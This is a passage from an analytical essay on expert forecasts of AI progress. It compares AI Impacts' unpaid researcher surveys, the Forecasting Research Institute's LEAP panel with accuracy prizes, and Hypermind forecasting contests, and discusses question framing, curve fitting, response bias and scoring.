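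Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes, even at short range. Accuracy also fell faster for border changes as forecasts looked further ahead. Weapons programmes need reactors, enrichment plants and years of work, so perhaps specialists had more evidence to go on. Many border changes followed sudden political collapses, such as the break-up of the Soviet Union three years after the first forecasts.

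For anyone choosing a panel, this finding suggests checking whether specialists beat generalists over a few years before relying on them for 25. However, it rests on only two subjects, and few countries changed in either respect. Tetlock and colleagues tested how fragile the results were by considering hypothetical outcomes. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, but a nuclear war before then would have removed it.

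The study compares people who differed in knowledge rather than rewards, so we can't use it to measure the effect of pay. We also can't measure that effect by comparing these forecasters with the tournament's participants, or either group with the energy specialists, because the groups answered different questions over different horizons and the tournament combined rewards with months of discussion.

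## Surveys of AI researchers without accuracy pay

Many of the best-known predicted dates for advanced AI come from surveys that pay researchers for their time but never score their answers. The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times at the research project AI Impacts. Its respondents publish AI research but few sell forecasts, so the argument that clients already give professional economists a reason to be accurate doesn't apply to them.

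The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. Respondents are to judge when this will be feasible, regardless of adoption, and to ignore any part of a task where being human is an advantage, as it is for a juror. They also assume that science continues without major disruption, so their dates don't account for the chance that a war delays research.

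### Four rounds, from 2016 to 2024

The first two rounds went to recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and used almost identical questions (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In 2023 the organisers added four publication venues and wrote to about 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15% of them took part. The survey took about 15 minutes and paid a flat $50.

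The fourth round ran in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

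The table shows the year by which the pooled answers reached a 50% chance, for the question about every task and for a second question about every occupation.

| Round | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Every occupation is automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
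| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first reported the 2022 survey's date for tasks as 2059, but later reports gave it as 2060.

In 2016, respondents put the 50% date for tasks 45 years away. By the end of 2024 it was less than 18 years away. Most of the change in the calendar date came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, about 14 months apart, when it moved 13 years earlier. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period, but the organisers had also tripled the number of venues. AI Impacts notes that the wider pool gave similar answers about the risk of human extinction, which is reassuring about the sample but doesn't show that the wider pool gave similar timelines. The five-year move between 2023 and 2024 is easier to interpret because both rounds drew on the same six venues.

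### A year or a probability

AI Impacts asks about dates in two formats. In the fixed-probability format, respondents give the number of years until the chance that an event has happened reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-year format, they give the probability that it will happen within each of three set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one format for the whole survey.

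In 2017 AI Impacts reported that answers in the first round differed greatly with the format of the question, which wouldn't happen if people had settled beliefs. Researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median of 40 years. Those asked for the probability in 40 years' time gave a median of 30%.

Both groups were random samples of the same respondents, so the format must account for most of the difference. The surveys can't show which answer is closer to what researchers believe, and many may have had no firm belief before the survey. AI Impacts uses both formats and combines the results, so its headline date is a compromise between two conflicting sets of answers.

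### How three answers become a curve

To combine the formats, the analysts turn each person's three answers into a curve giving the chance that the event will have happened by each future year. They choose the curve that passes closest to the three answers from the gamma distributions, a flexible family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%.

Suppose a respondent puts the chance at 10% after 8 years, 50% after 25 and 90% after 58. The curve

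P(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/15) × e^(−*t*/15)

fits all three almost exactly. The analysts can then read off a probability for any year, including years that nobody asked about. On a curve of this shape, the 30% that researchers gave for 40 years ahead would correspond to a 50% date 61 years ahead. The change of format was therefore worth about two decades, more than the entire movement in the headline date between 2016 and 2024.

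Curve fitting is fairly harmless when the answers surround the date of interest, as they do in this example. It matters more for sceptics in the fixed-year format. A respondent might give 3% for 10 years, 10% for 20 and 30% for 40. A gamma curve and a lognormal curve, another common choice, can both come within about a percentage point of all three answers. The gamma curve reaches 50% after about 62 years and the lognormal after about 65, but they reach 90% after about 144 and 209 years respectively. The respondent's answers give no reason to prefer either of these later figures. Both curves also eventually approach 100%, so neither can represent someone who thinks there is a real chance that the event will never happen.

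Finally, the analysts pool the curves by averaging everyone's probability for each year, then find the year in which the average reaches 50%. For example, three respondents might have curves with the same shape as the one above that reach 50% after 20, 30 and 200 years.

| Way of combining the three | Result |
|---|---|
| Median of the 50% dates | 30 years |
| Average of the three curves | 38 years |
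| Average of the 50% dates | 83 years |

Averaging the curves gives the sceptic limited influence. If she changed her answer from 200 years to 2,000, the pooled date would move only from 38 years to 40. But the pooled figures are easy to misread. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 round, gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. That could mean that most respondents thought it slightly possible, or that one in ten was sure of it and the rest ruled it out. The choice of method matters enough that AI Impacts (2024) published a separate report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyse the answers.

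### Every task or every occupation

The second main question is about what AI Impacts calls full automation of labour, the point at which every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", according to the definition quoted by the technology news site VentureBeat.

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but in all four rounds the pooled answers put it more than half a century later. Random assignment again rules out differences between the groups of respondents as the explanation. *AI Impacts Survey*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses the 2023 results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

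According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers say the reason for the gap is unclear, and that differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. One such difference is that, just before answering the occupation question, respondents consider particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and name one they expect to be among the last to be automated. After picturing the hardest case, they may well give a later date than they would for "every task", which is easy to imagine as an average task.

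Curve fitting may add to the gap. In 2023 the 50% date for occupations was 93 years away, far beyond any horizon in the fixed-year format, so for many respondents that part of the curve must have come from the fitted formula.

The forecasts also contain smaller inconsistencies. VentureBeat reports that in the 2023 round, the pooled forecast for machines solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years, three years later than the forecast for machines being able to do every task. It would be odd for machines to surpass people at everything, including mathematical research, and then need three more years to solve such a problem. The two forecasts aren't strictly contradictory, though, since machines could outperform mathematicians and still be unable to solve one.

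The task dates get most of the attention. A reader who saw only the occupation dates would think AI researchers expected full automation around the end of the century.

### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also ask about narrower achievements, some of which AI systems have since reached.

| Milestone | 50% date | Round | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2016 | In 2023, teachers marked ChatGPT's essays above pupils' |
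| Download and fine-tune a large language model unaided | by 2028 | 2023 | Very probably reached by September 2026 |
| Build a payment processing website unaided | by 2028 | 2023 | Very probably reached by September 2026 |

The evidence on essays comes from a study by Steffen Herbold and colleagues, in which teachers graded argumentative essays without knowing who or what wrote them. The survey question was about a history essay that would also pass a plagiarism check, so the study matches it closely but not exactly.

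The evidence on the other two items, fine-tuning a model and building a website, is indirect. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Systems this capable should be able to do both tasks, but nobody seems to have published a test against the survey's exact wording. The same paper describes an automated pipeline that produced a research paper good enough to pass peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. It also reports that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, so the survey's item on the occupation of AI researcher remains open.

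All three milestones seem to have come early, which fits the tournament described earlier, where specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress in language models. But a check made in 2026 is likely to find early arrivals, because a milestone with a 50% date in 2045, for example, can only have come early or still be pending. The forecasts should instead be judged by how much probability they gave to an arrival by now. If the 2016 forecast for essays had the shape of the curve above and reached 50% after ten years, it implied about a 33% chance of success within seven years, so success in that time was not very surprising.

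Several such events would normally be stronger evidence than one, but all three came from the same advance in language models. Better evidence will come by 2033, when the ten-year forecasts from the 2023 round can be checked. TIME (2024) reports that respondents in that round gave most milestones, including writing a bestselling novel, better than even odds of happening in that time.

### Which faults accuracy pay could reach

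A respondent who spends 15 minutes on dozens of judgements can't do much research on any of them. The $50 fee is generous, at $200 an hour, but she receives the same amount whether her answers are thoughtful or careless. Even so, in 2023 an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

Accuracy pay might well reduce carelessness, as it did among the online workers who forecast vaccinations and oil prices, but it would probably have little effect on the headline date. Random errors by 1,580 people largely cancel out, and pooling limits the influence of extreme answers. More effort would change the date only if careless answers tend to err in one direction, for example because people type the first round number they think of and those numbers tend to be too low.

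The organisers also could not pay for accuracy on a 2042 forecast soon enough to be useful, but they could pay for accuracy on milestones due within two or three years. AI Impacts already assigns question versions at random, so it could offer accuracy pay on those milestones to a random half of its respondents and check whether that half also gives different long-range dates. This trial would show whether pay changes long-range answers, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

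#### Framing

Accuracy pay seems much less likely to remove the difference between the two formats. The students in Nairobi stayed just as close to an arbitrary number when a correct answer was worth more than a month's income. A questionnaire that mentions 10, 20 and 40 years presents respondents with numbers in much the same way. A forecaster with money at stake might think longer about the probability for 40 years ahead but still start from the numbers in the question.

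The organisers might be able to narrow the gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations more cheaply than by paying respondents. They could ask the same people both questions, point out any contradiction, and let them revise their answers. A flat fee or a bonus would not prompt people to reconcile the two answers if each person had given only one.

#### Vague definitions

No one has said how a judge would establish that machines can do *every* task more cheaply than people. An organiser offering accuracy pay would have to write a criterion for this, which would be valuable, but an unpaid survey could use the same criterion.

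Looser definitions give very different results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% said it already existed. The poll is small, and its respondents may differ from those of AI Impacts. Even so, a fifth of researchers would be unlikely to say that machines can already do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

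#### People who don't answer

With a 10% response rate, the people who reply could differ from those who don't. In a discussion thread, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a hypothetical example. If 20% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and they are three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up roughly 40% of the sample. People who expect rapid progress would be overrepresented in the same way if they were more likely to respond.

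To limit non-response bias, AI Impacts writes to each researcher individually, sends reminders, and describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It points out that surveys with more than 20,000 invitations typically get a response rate of about 10%. Another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers got 4%. In 2023 the organisers looked up details of people who had not replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. A representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

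In the strongest check for self-selection, respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median chance of extinction or similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that worried researchers drove that result. The check is less informative about the dates, because the invitation describes the survey as being about progress, without mentioning danger, and researchers who are enthusiastic about progress may be more likely to reply.

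Accuracy pay could make this problem worse, because it appeals most to people who are confident in their forecasts. A higher flat fee would work better. AI Impacts suggests paying some randomly chosen people much more than $50 and comparing their answers with everyone else's, which would measure how much the reluctant respondents differ.

Paying for accuracy would not affect researchers who are never invited to the survey. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that supply the mailing list. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier laboratories. If academics also expect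 later dates, including the missing company researchers would make the pooled forecast earlier. Academics may also have professional reasons for caution. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces their dislike of speculation to the "AI winters", when the field lost credibility after promising too much.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that surveys may favour people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both could be true, and nobody has measured how either affects the forecast dates.

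### The case for asking anyway

AI Impacts doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable. In describing its method, it concedes that respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be very wrong. But it argues that governments already act on guesses about AI, often without acknowledging them, and that the stated guesses of thousands of informed people are usually better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. The surveys have also disproved the old claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about catastrophe, since the median respondent in every round gave it at least a 5% chance.

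Large surveys can show how opinion varies by region or workplace, and they can test several wordings of a question. A panel of 20 is too small to do either. Answers differed between the two question formats and between tasks and occupations, which reflects poorly on the surveys. But we know about these differences because AI Impacts had enough respondents to assign them different wordings at random. Answers to a contest with a single wording would also depend on that wording, and there would be no way to detect it.

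Repeating the survey helps with the framing problem. If a question's wording makes everyone's date 20 years too late in each round, the change between rounds is still informative. The date for tasks moved earlier in every round, and the date for occupations did so in the last two. Because they agree, the shift towards earlier dates is more credible than either date alone. Comparing rounds this way depends on keeping the questions almost unchanged, even the flawed ones. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed the same field in 2019 but reworded many questions, so their results can't fill the gap between 2016 and 2022.

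Paying 2,000 respondents $50 each costs only about $100,000, and the organisers don't have to score answers or keep operating until 2042. They can also ask about outcomes that no judge could settle. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which does offer accuracy pay, needs questions that can be resolved in time for scoring.

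## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: accuracy pay for forecasts about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Unlike AI Impacts, it questions the same people every month and offers prizes for accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the first three surveys, or waves. In total, 339 experts completed at least one of these: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat some questions annually, so it can see when individuals change their minds.

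### Who joined

The institute wanted people policymakers would be likely to consult. It looked for highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, contributors to leading AI models and staff at think tanks, but few of them joined.

| Where the institute found them | People in the sampling frame | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
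| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

These figures differ from the ones above because the institute later reclassified panellists by their current jobs. The table covers only 280 of the 339 experts. The rest presumably joined in other ways, such as through recommendations from people already invited.

The overall rate is 7%, compared with 10% for AI Impacts' latest survey. LEAP pays far more in total, but it takes at least half an hour every month, while the survey takes 15 minutes once, so we can't tell from the two rates whether accuracy pay attracts or deters experts.

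In the first wave, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited. Effective altruism is a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible, and many people in it worry about advanced AI. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, so that each laboratory employee counts about twice. This hardly changes the main results, which suggests that imbalances in the traits the institute measured had little effect on them. However, the weighting doesn't help if the laboratory staff who joined think differently from colleagues who declined.

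The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4%. Several panellists also decline to answer questions on which they have inside information, so the panel loses some forecasts from the people who know most.

### Fees, prizes and waiting times

Panellists receive a flat fee for each survey they complete, whatever they answer. The hourly rates below are based on each group's median time. They are probably too high, because the timer stops when someone leaves the page, even to do research.

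| Group | Flat fee per survey | Median time | Fee per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes | about $227 |
| Superforecasters | $83.33 | 90 minutes | about $56 |
| Public | $8.00 | 29 minutes | about $17 |

Accuracy prizes come on top of the fee. The institute scores probabilities with the Brier score, single estimates with squared error, and quantile forecasts with the quantile score. For a 25% quantile, this score penalises a forecast that is too high three times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. The institute then rescales the scores so that hard questions, or questions whose answers are large numbers, don't dominate the total.

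The scoring appendix doesn't state how much the prizes are worth or when the institute will pay them, and it leaves the full method to later updates. The institute does promise that answering a question will never reduce a panellist's chance of a prize, which removes the incentive, found on some public platforms, to skip uncertain questions. But the phrase "chance of a prize" suggests that payment may not rise steadily with accuracy. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can encourage extreme forecasts, as in the contests described earlier.

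Each wave also has prizes for the best written explanations. People and language models jointly judge the entries, using criteria the institute keeps secret so that panellists can't tailor their writing to them.

#### What happens to questions about 2030 and 2040

Many questions ask about several dates at once, and how long panellists must wait for a score depends on the date and the subject.

| Question | Dates | What settles it |
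|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Start of 2026, 2028 and 2031 | Results from Epoch AI, which runs the test |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 2027 and 2030 | Company reports, or the institute with at least three outside experts |
| Whether AI has helped solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 2027, 2030 and 2040 | The Clay Mathematics Institute's recognition of the solution, and a panel of five mathematicians |
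| General speed of AI progress | End of 2030 | A vote of the panel |
| AI's impact on society compared with past technologies | End of 2040 | Nothing |

The institute can't score forecasts for the end of 2030 until 2031, well after the panel's first three years, and it can't score forecasts for 2040 until a decade after that. The appendix describes no interim payment for either. For the question about AI's impact on society, which is too subjective to settle, the institute offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations and no reward for accuracy.

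If reliable data are missing when a question's resolution date arrives, the institute will ask panellists for their best estimate of the true figure and score forecasts against that. It may also score some forecasts against those of other panellists, by reciprocal scoring or choice-matching, which would let it pay early. The institute scored no questions this way in the first three waves and was still running experiments to choose a method.

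So the accuracy prizes mainly reward forecasts for the next two or three years. They may still improve later forecasts, because someone who studies how quickly driverless taxis are spreading in order to forecast 2027 will probably use what she learns for 2030. Nobody has tested whether this happens. It seems least likely for questions with no early date, such as the one about the general speed of progress.

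### The case for accuracy pay

Murphy and colleagues argue that survey respondents have little time and may use their answers to express what they want to happen. They also say that forecasters lack an incentive to be accurate when their reward doesn't depend on accuracy, and they give AI Impacts' surveys as an example of the usual flat payment. As evidence that accuracy pay works better, they cite the 2021 trial by Karger and colleagues.

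In that trial, accuracy prizes improved online workers' forecasts on questions less than four weeks ahead, compared with a group who knew that nobody would score them. This is reasonable evidence that scoring makes casual forecasters more careful about things they can look up. It provides little evidence about how prizes affect experts' forecasts for 2030, and no evidence about whether prizes add much when those experts already receive $167 for each survey.

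Judging by the panel's figures, money doesn't seem to be the main influence on effort. Superforecasters receive half the experts' fee but spend twice as long on each survey. Almost half of their explanations are over 100 words, compared with a quarter of the experts'. Superforecasters earned their title by forecasting accurately, and they may care more about their record than about either payment.

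LEAP can't measure the effect of accuracy pay unless the institute withholds the prizes from a random half of its experts.

Even if the prizes change nobody's behaviour, the institute can also use the scores, after a few years, to identify which panellists have been accurate about AI and report what they expect in the longer run. A track record on AI would be better evidence than one in geopolitics. In a first attempt with members of the public, whose accuracy it knew from other studies, the institute found only weak links between accuracy and expectations about AI. Those who had been more accurate expected somewhat slower progress in drug discovery and driverless cars, but more AI investment.

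#### Reading the fine print

Scoring also changes what forecasters pay attention to. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, explains how he answered the question about the Millennium Prize Problems. He found that the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution, so a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. He put that chance at 2% and noted that his Brier score would benefit.

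Mayland gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The typical expert and the typical superforecaster both gave about 20% for 2030. Mayland thought the others might have given less weight to a public statement by the head of Google DeepMind, or more weight to the two-year rule.

His method is sensible and should make his forecasts more accurate. But readers would be wrong to take the panel's 20% as the chance that AI will have helped solve such a problem by 2030, because a solution published in 2029 would come too late to count. A precise criterion makes a forecast easier to score, but the forecast may then be about a narrower question than the one readers have in mind.

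### What share of the panel will call progress "rapid"?

The question about the general speed of progress caused the most trouble. It describes three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes with occasional help. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and write novels that a mainstream publisher would accept. In the rapid scenario, no freelance engineer can outperform AI, and it completes years of research in days, weeks or months.

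In December 2030, the institute will ask its panel which scenario fits best. In the first wave, it asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each one. Experts' answers averaged 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

The report, published in November 2025, gave the first figure as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. A footnote described the question in yet another way, as the probability that panellists would choose "rapid". Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a forecaster with consistent beliefs could give a different answer to each version.

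Take someone who thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects most of the panel to choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress really is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. Her probability that most of the panel will choose it is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%.

The institute actually asked about the share of the panel. Suppose she gives "rapid" a 23% chance of being true, and expects 85% of panellists to choose it if it is true and 20% if it isn't. The share she expects on average is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%, which is her best answer if the institute scores it by squared error. If the institute used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%.

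The difference is larger in the other direction. If she had the same view of the panel and answered 23%, she would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance, because 0.05 × 85% + 0.95 × 20% ≈ 23%. If she expected the panel to be almost unanimous and right, the same answer would mean she thought rapid progress had close to a 23% chance. The published average is consistent with either belief.

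#### The critics' case and the institute's reply

The critics suspected that many panellists had answered the wrong version of the question. The scenarios take up about three pages, and the question isn't repeated after them. One superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it. The researchers themselves described the question in three ways, so respondents could easily have read it differently too, and nobody can now tell how many answered the wrong version. In the third wave, the institute had to drop a question about AI in schools because people had interpreted it in opposite ways.

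One critic also objected to the scenarios, because panellists had to choose the best match of three and even the slow one includes household robots that he considered very unlikely by 2030. A panellist who expects less progress than that can only choose "slow". Seeing so much progress labelled as slow may also change what panellists consider normal, much as an arbitrary number influenced the students in Nairobi.

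The institute replied that it wanted to be able to score the answers. Votes can be counted in 2030 even if people still disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, who helps to run the panel, added that a respondent who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful forecast of what the others will say. He also thought the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several questions.

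Counting votes makes the question scorable, but the result depends on who votes. The survey described the panel to its members as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, whereas the 339 experts in the report were about 22% computer scientists and 20% economists. The institute also plans to reward the voters in 2030 based on how their answers compare with one another's. Under reciprocal scoring, voters would have some reason to choose the label they expect others to choose.

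The critics proposed asking people for their own probability of each scenario and, separately, how they thought the panel would vote. The institute could have scored the predicted vote and published the probability as an opinion. The same wave already included an unscored question about AI's impact on society.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It also corrected *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, according to a comment under the post. By then the original wording had spread, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025), for example, had presented the 23% as a probability in a December blog post.

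### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score that any AI model would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. The 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, and the model reached the panel's median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

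A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so a difference of a few problems can look like an enormous miss. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by at least one of the five models by only two, from three to five.

The best score among several models is also likely to be high when the test is short. A model that typically solves 15% of such problems has about a 6% chance of solving five or more out of 15. If ten equally good models each made an independent attempt, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 47%. Real models tend to solve the same problems, so the actual chance is lower, but a careful forecaster would still have allowed for it. The median expert probably underestimated both the models and the effect of asking for the best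 score on a short test.

The second case is a forecast of a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours.

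| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year when a model reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and close to the other two medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

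The experts' two answers also fit together poorly. To go from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. At that rate it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the experts' median answer was 2030. These are medians from separate questions, so perhaps few individuals gave this pair of answers, but the typical expert seems to have expected the trend to slow sharply within months. The superforecasters' answers imply a much smaller slowdown.

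Both cases are consistent with the earlier tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters underestimated language models. But the first errors to appear are bound to be underestimates, as with the milestones in AI Impacts' surveys, because a forecast can't be shown to be too high until its date arrives. The panel's full record on questions due at the end of 2026 will be a fairer test.

### When will the panel agree that general AI exists?

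In the same spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Under its definition, an AGI system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour and still qualify.

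The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, assuming it will happen, a central date of 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a central date of 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100, so it isn't the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough estimate of the overall chance by then.

| By the year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
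|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This time the institute asked for the probability of a majority, which is easier to interpret than a share of votes, but the answer is still a forecast about the panel. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks her colleagues will need five years to accept it should answer 2050.

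AI Impacts' latest survey put the 50% date for machines doing every task at 2042. That is about 15 years earlier than LEAP's date, even though the milestone is harder in most respects, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. We can't conclude that accuracy pay made LEAP's experts more cautious. They come from different professions, they had to allow for the panel's slowness to agree, and the institute takes the median of their answers instead of averaging curves. A prize that depends on a vote in 2050 also can't have had much influence on them.

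#### Changes of mind and later waves

LEAP can better show whether the same people have changed their minds. In spring 2026 the institute repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040, which uses a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's answers changed little, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. These figures come from the question that will never be scored, but they can't be the result of replacing one sample with another, which is always possible when AI Impacts surveys a new group of researchers.

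Another dispute about a summary followed the fifth wave, in which panelists were asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's blog post made the superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer.

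More recent waves have moved to subjects that are harder to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. The tenth wave, described in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about the benefits of rapid progress, such as longer lives and fewer deaths from disease. Those forecasts can be scored only if progress is rapid.

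## Prize contests, markets and scoring platforms for AI milestones

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on how quickly AI would improve, run on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. Entrants predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four standard tests by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each test had a $5,000 prize pool for 60 to 70 participants, or about $20 per person for each yearly forecast. The first forecasts resolved after ten months.

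| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

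The best MATH score at the start was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 percentage points, but it rose by 43, to 50.3%. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Bad luck made the MATH error look worse, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question resolved.

Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety earned a high hourly rate and could enter any range, whereas the Hypermind prizes may have been too small to encourage much work, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. Samotsvety still gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50% by 2026, and a system passed that level in 2022. Both the forecasters paid for accuracy and those paid a generous fee underestimated progress in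 mathematics, which suggests that more money would not have fixed the problem.

### Paid and unpaid forecasters on the same tests

A year later the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, compared several groups' 2022 forecasts of these scores. He ranked Metaculus, a public website where people forecast mainly for points, slightly ahead of his own forecasts. The AI specialists from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came next, then its superforecasters, and finally the paid Hypermind forecasters.

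The Hypermind group had the advantage of forecasting a month later than Steinhardt and Metaculus. Steinhardt had also publicly warned that the group's MMLU forecast of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing methods should already give about 74%.

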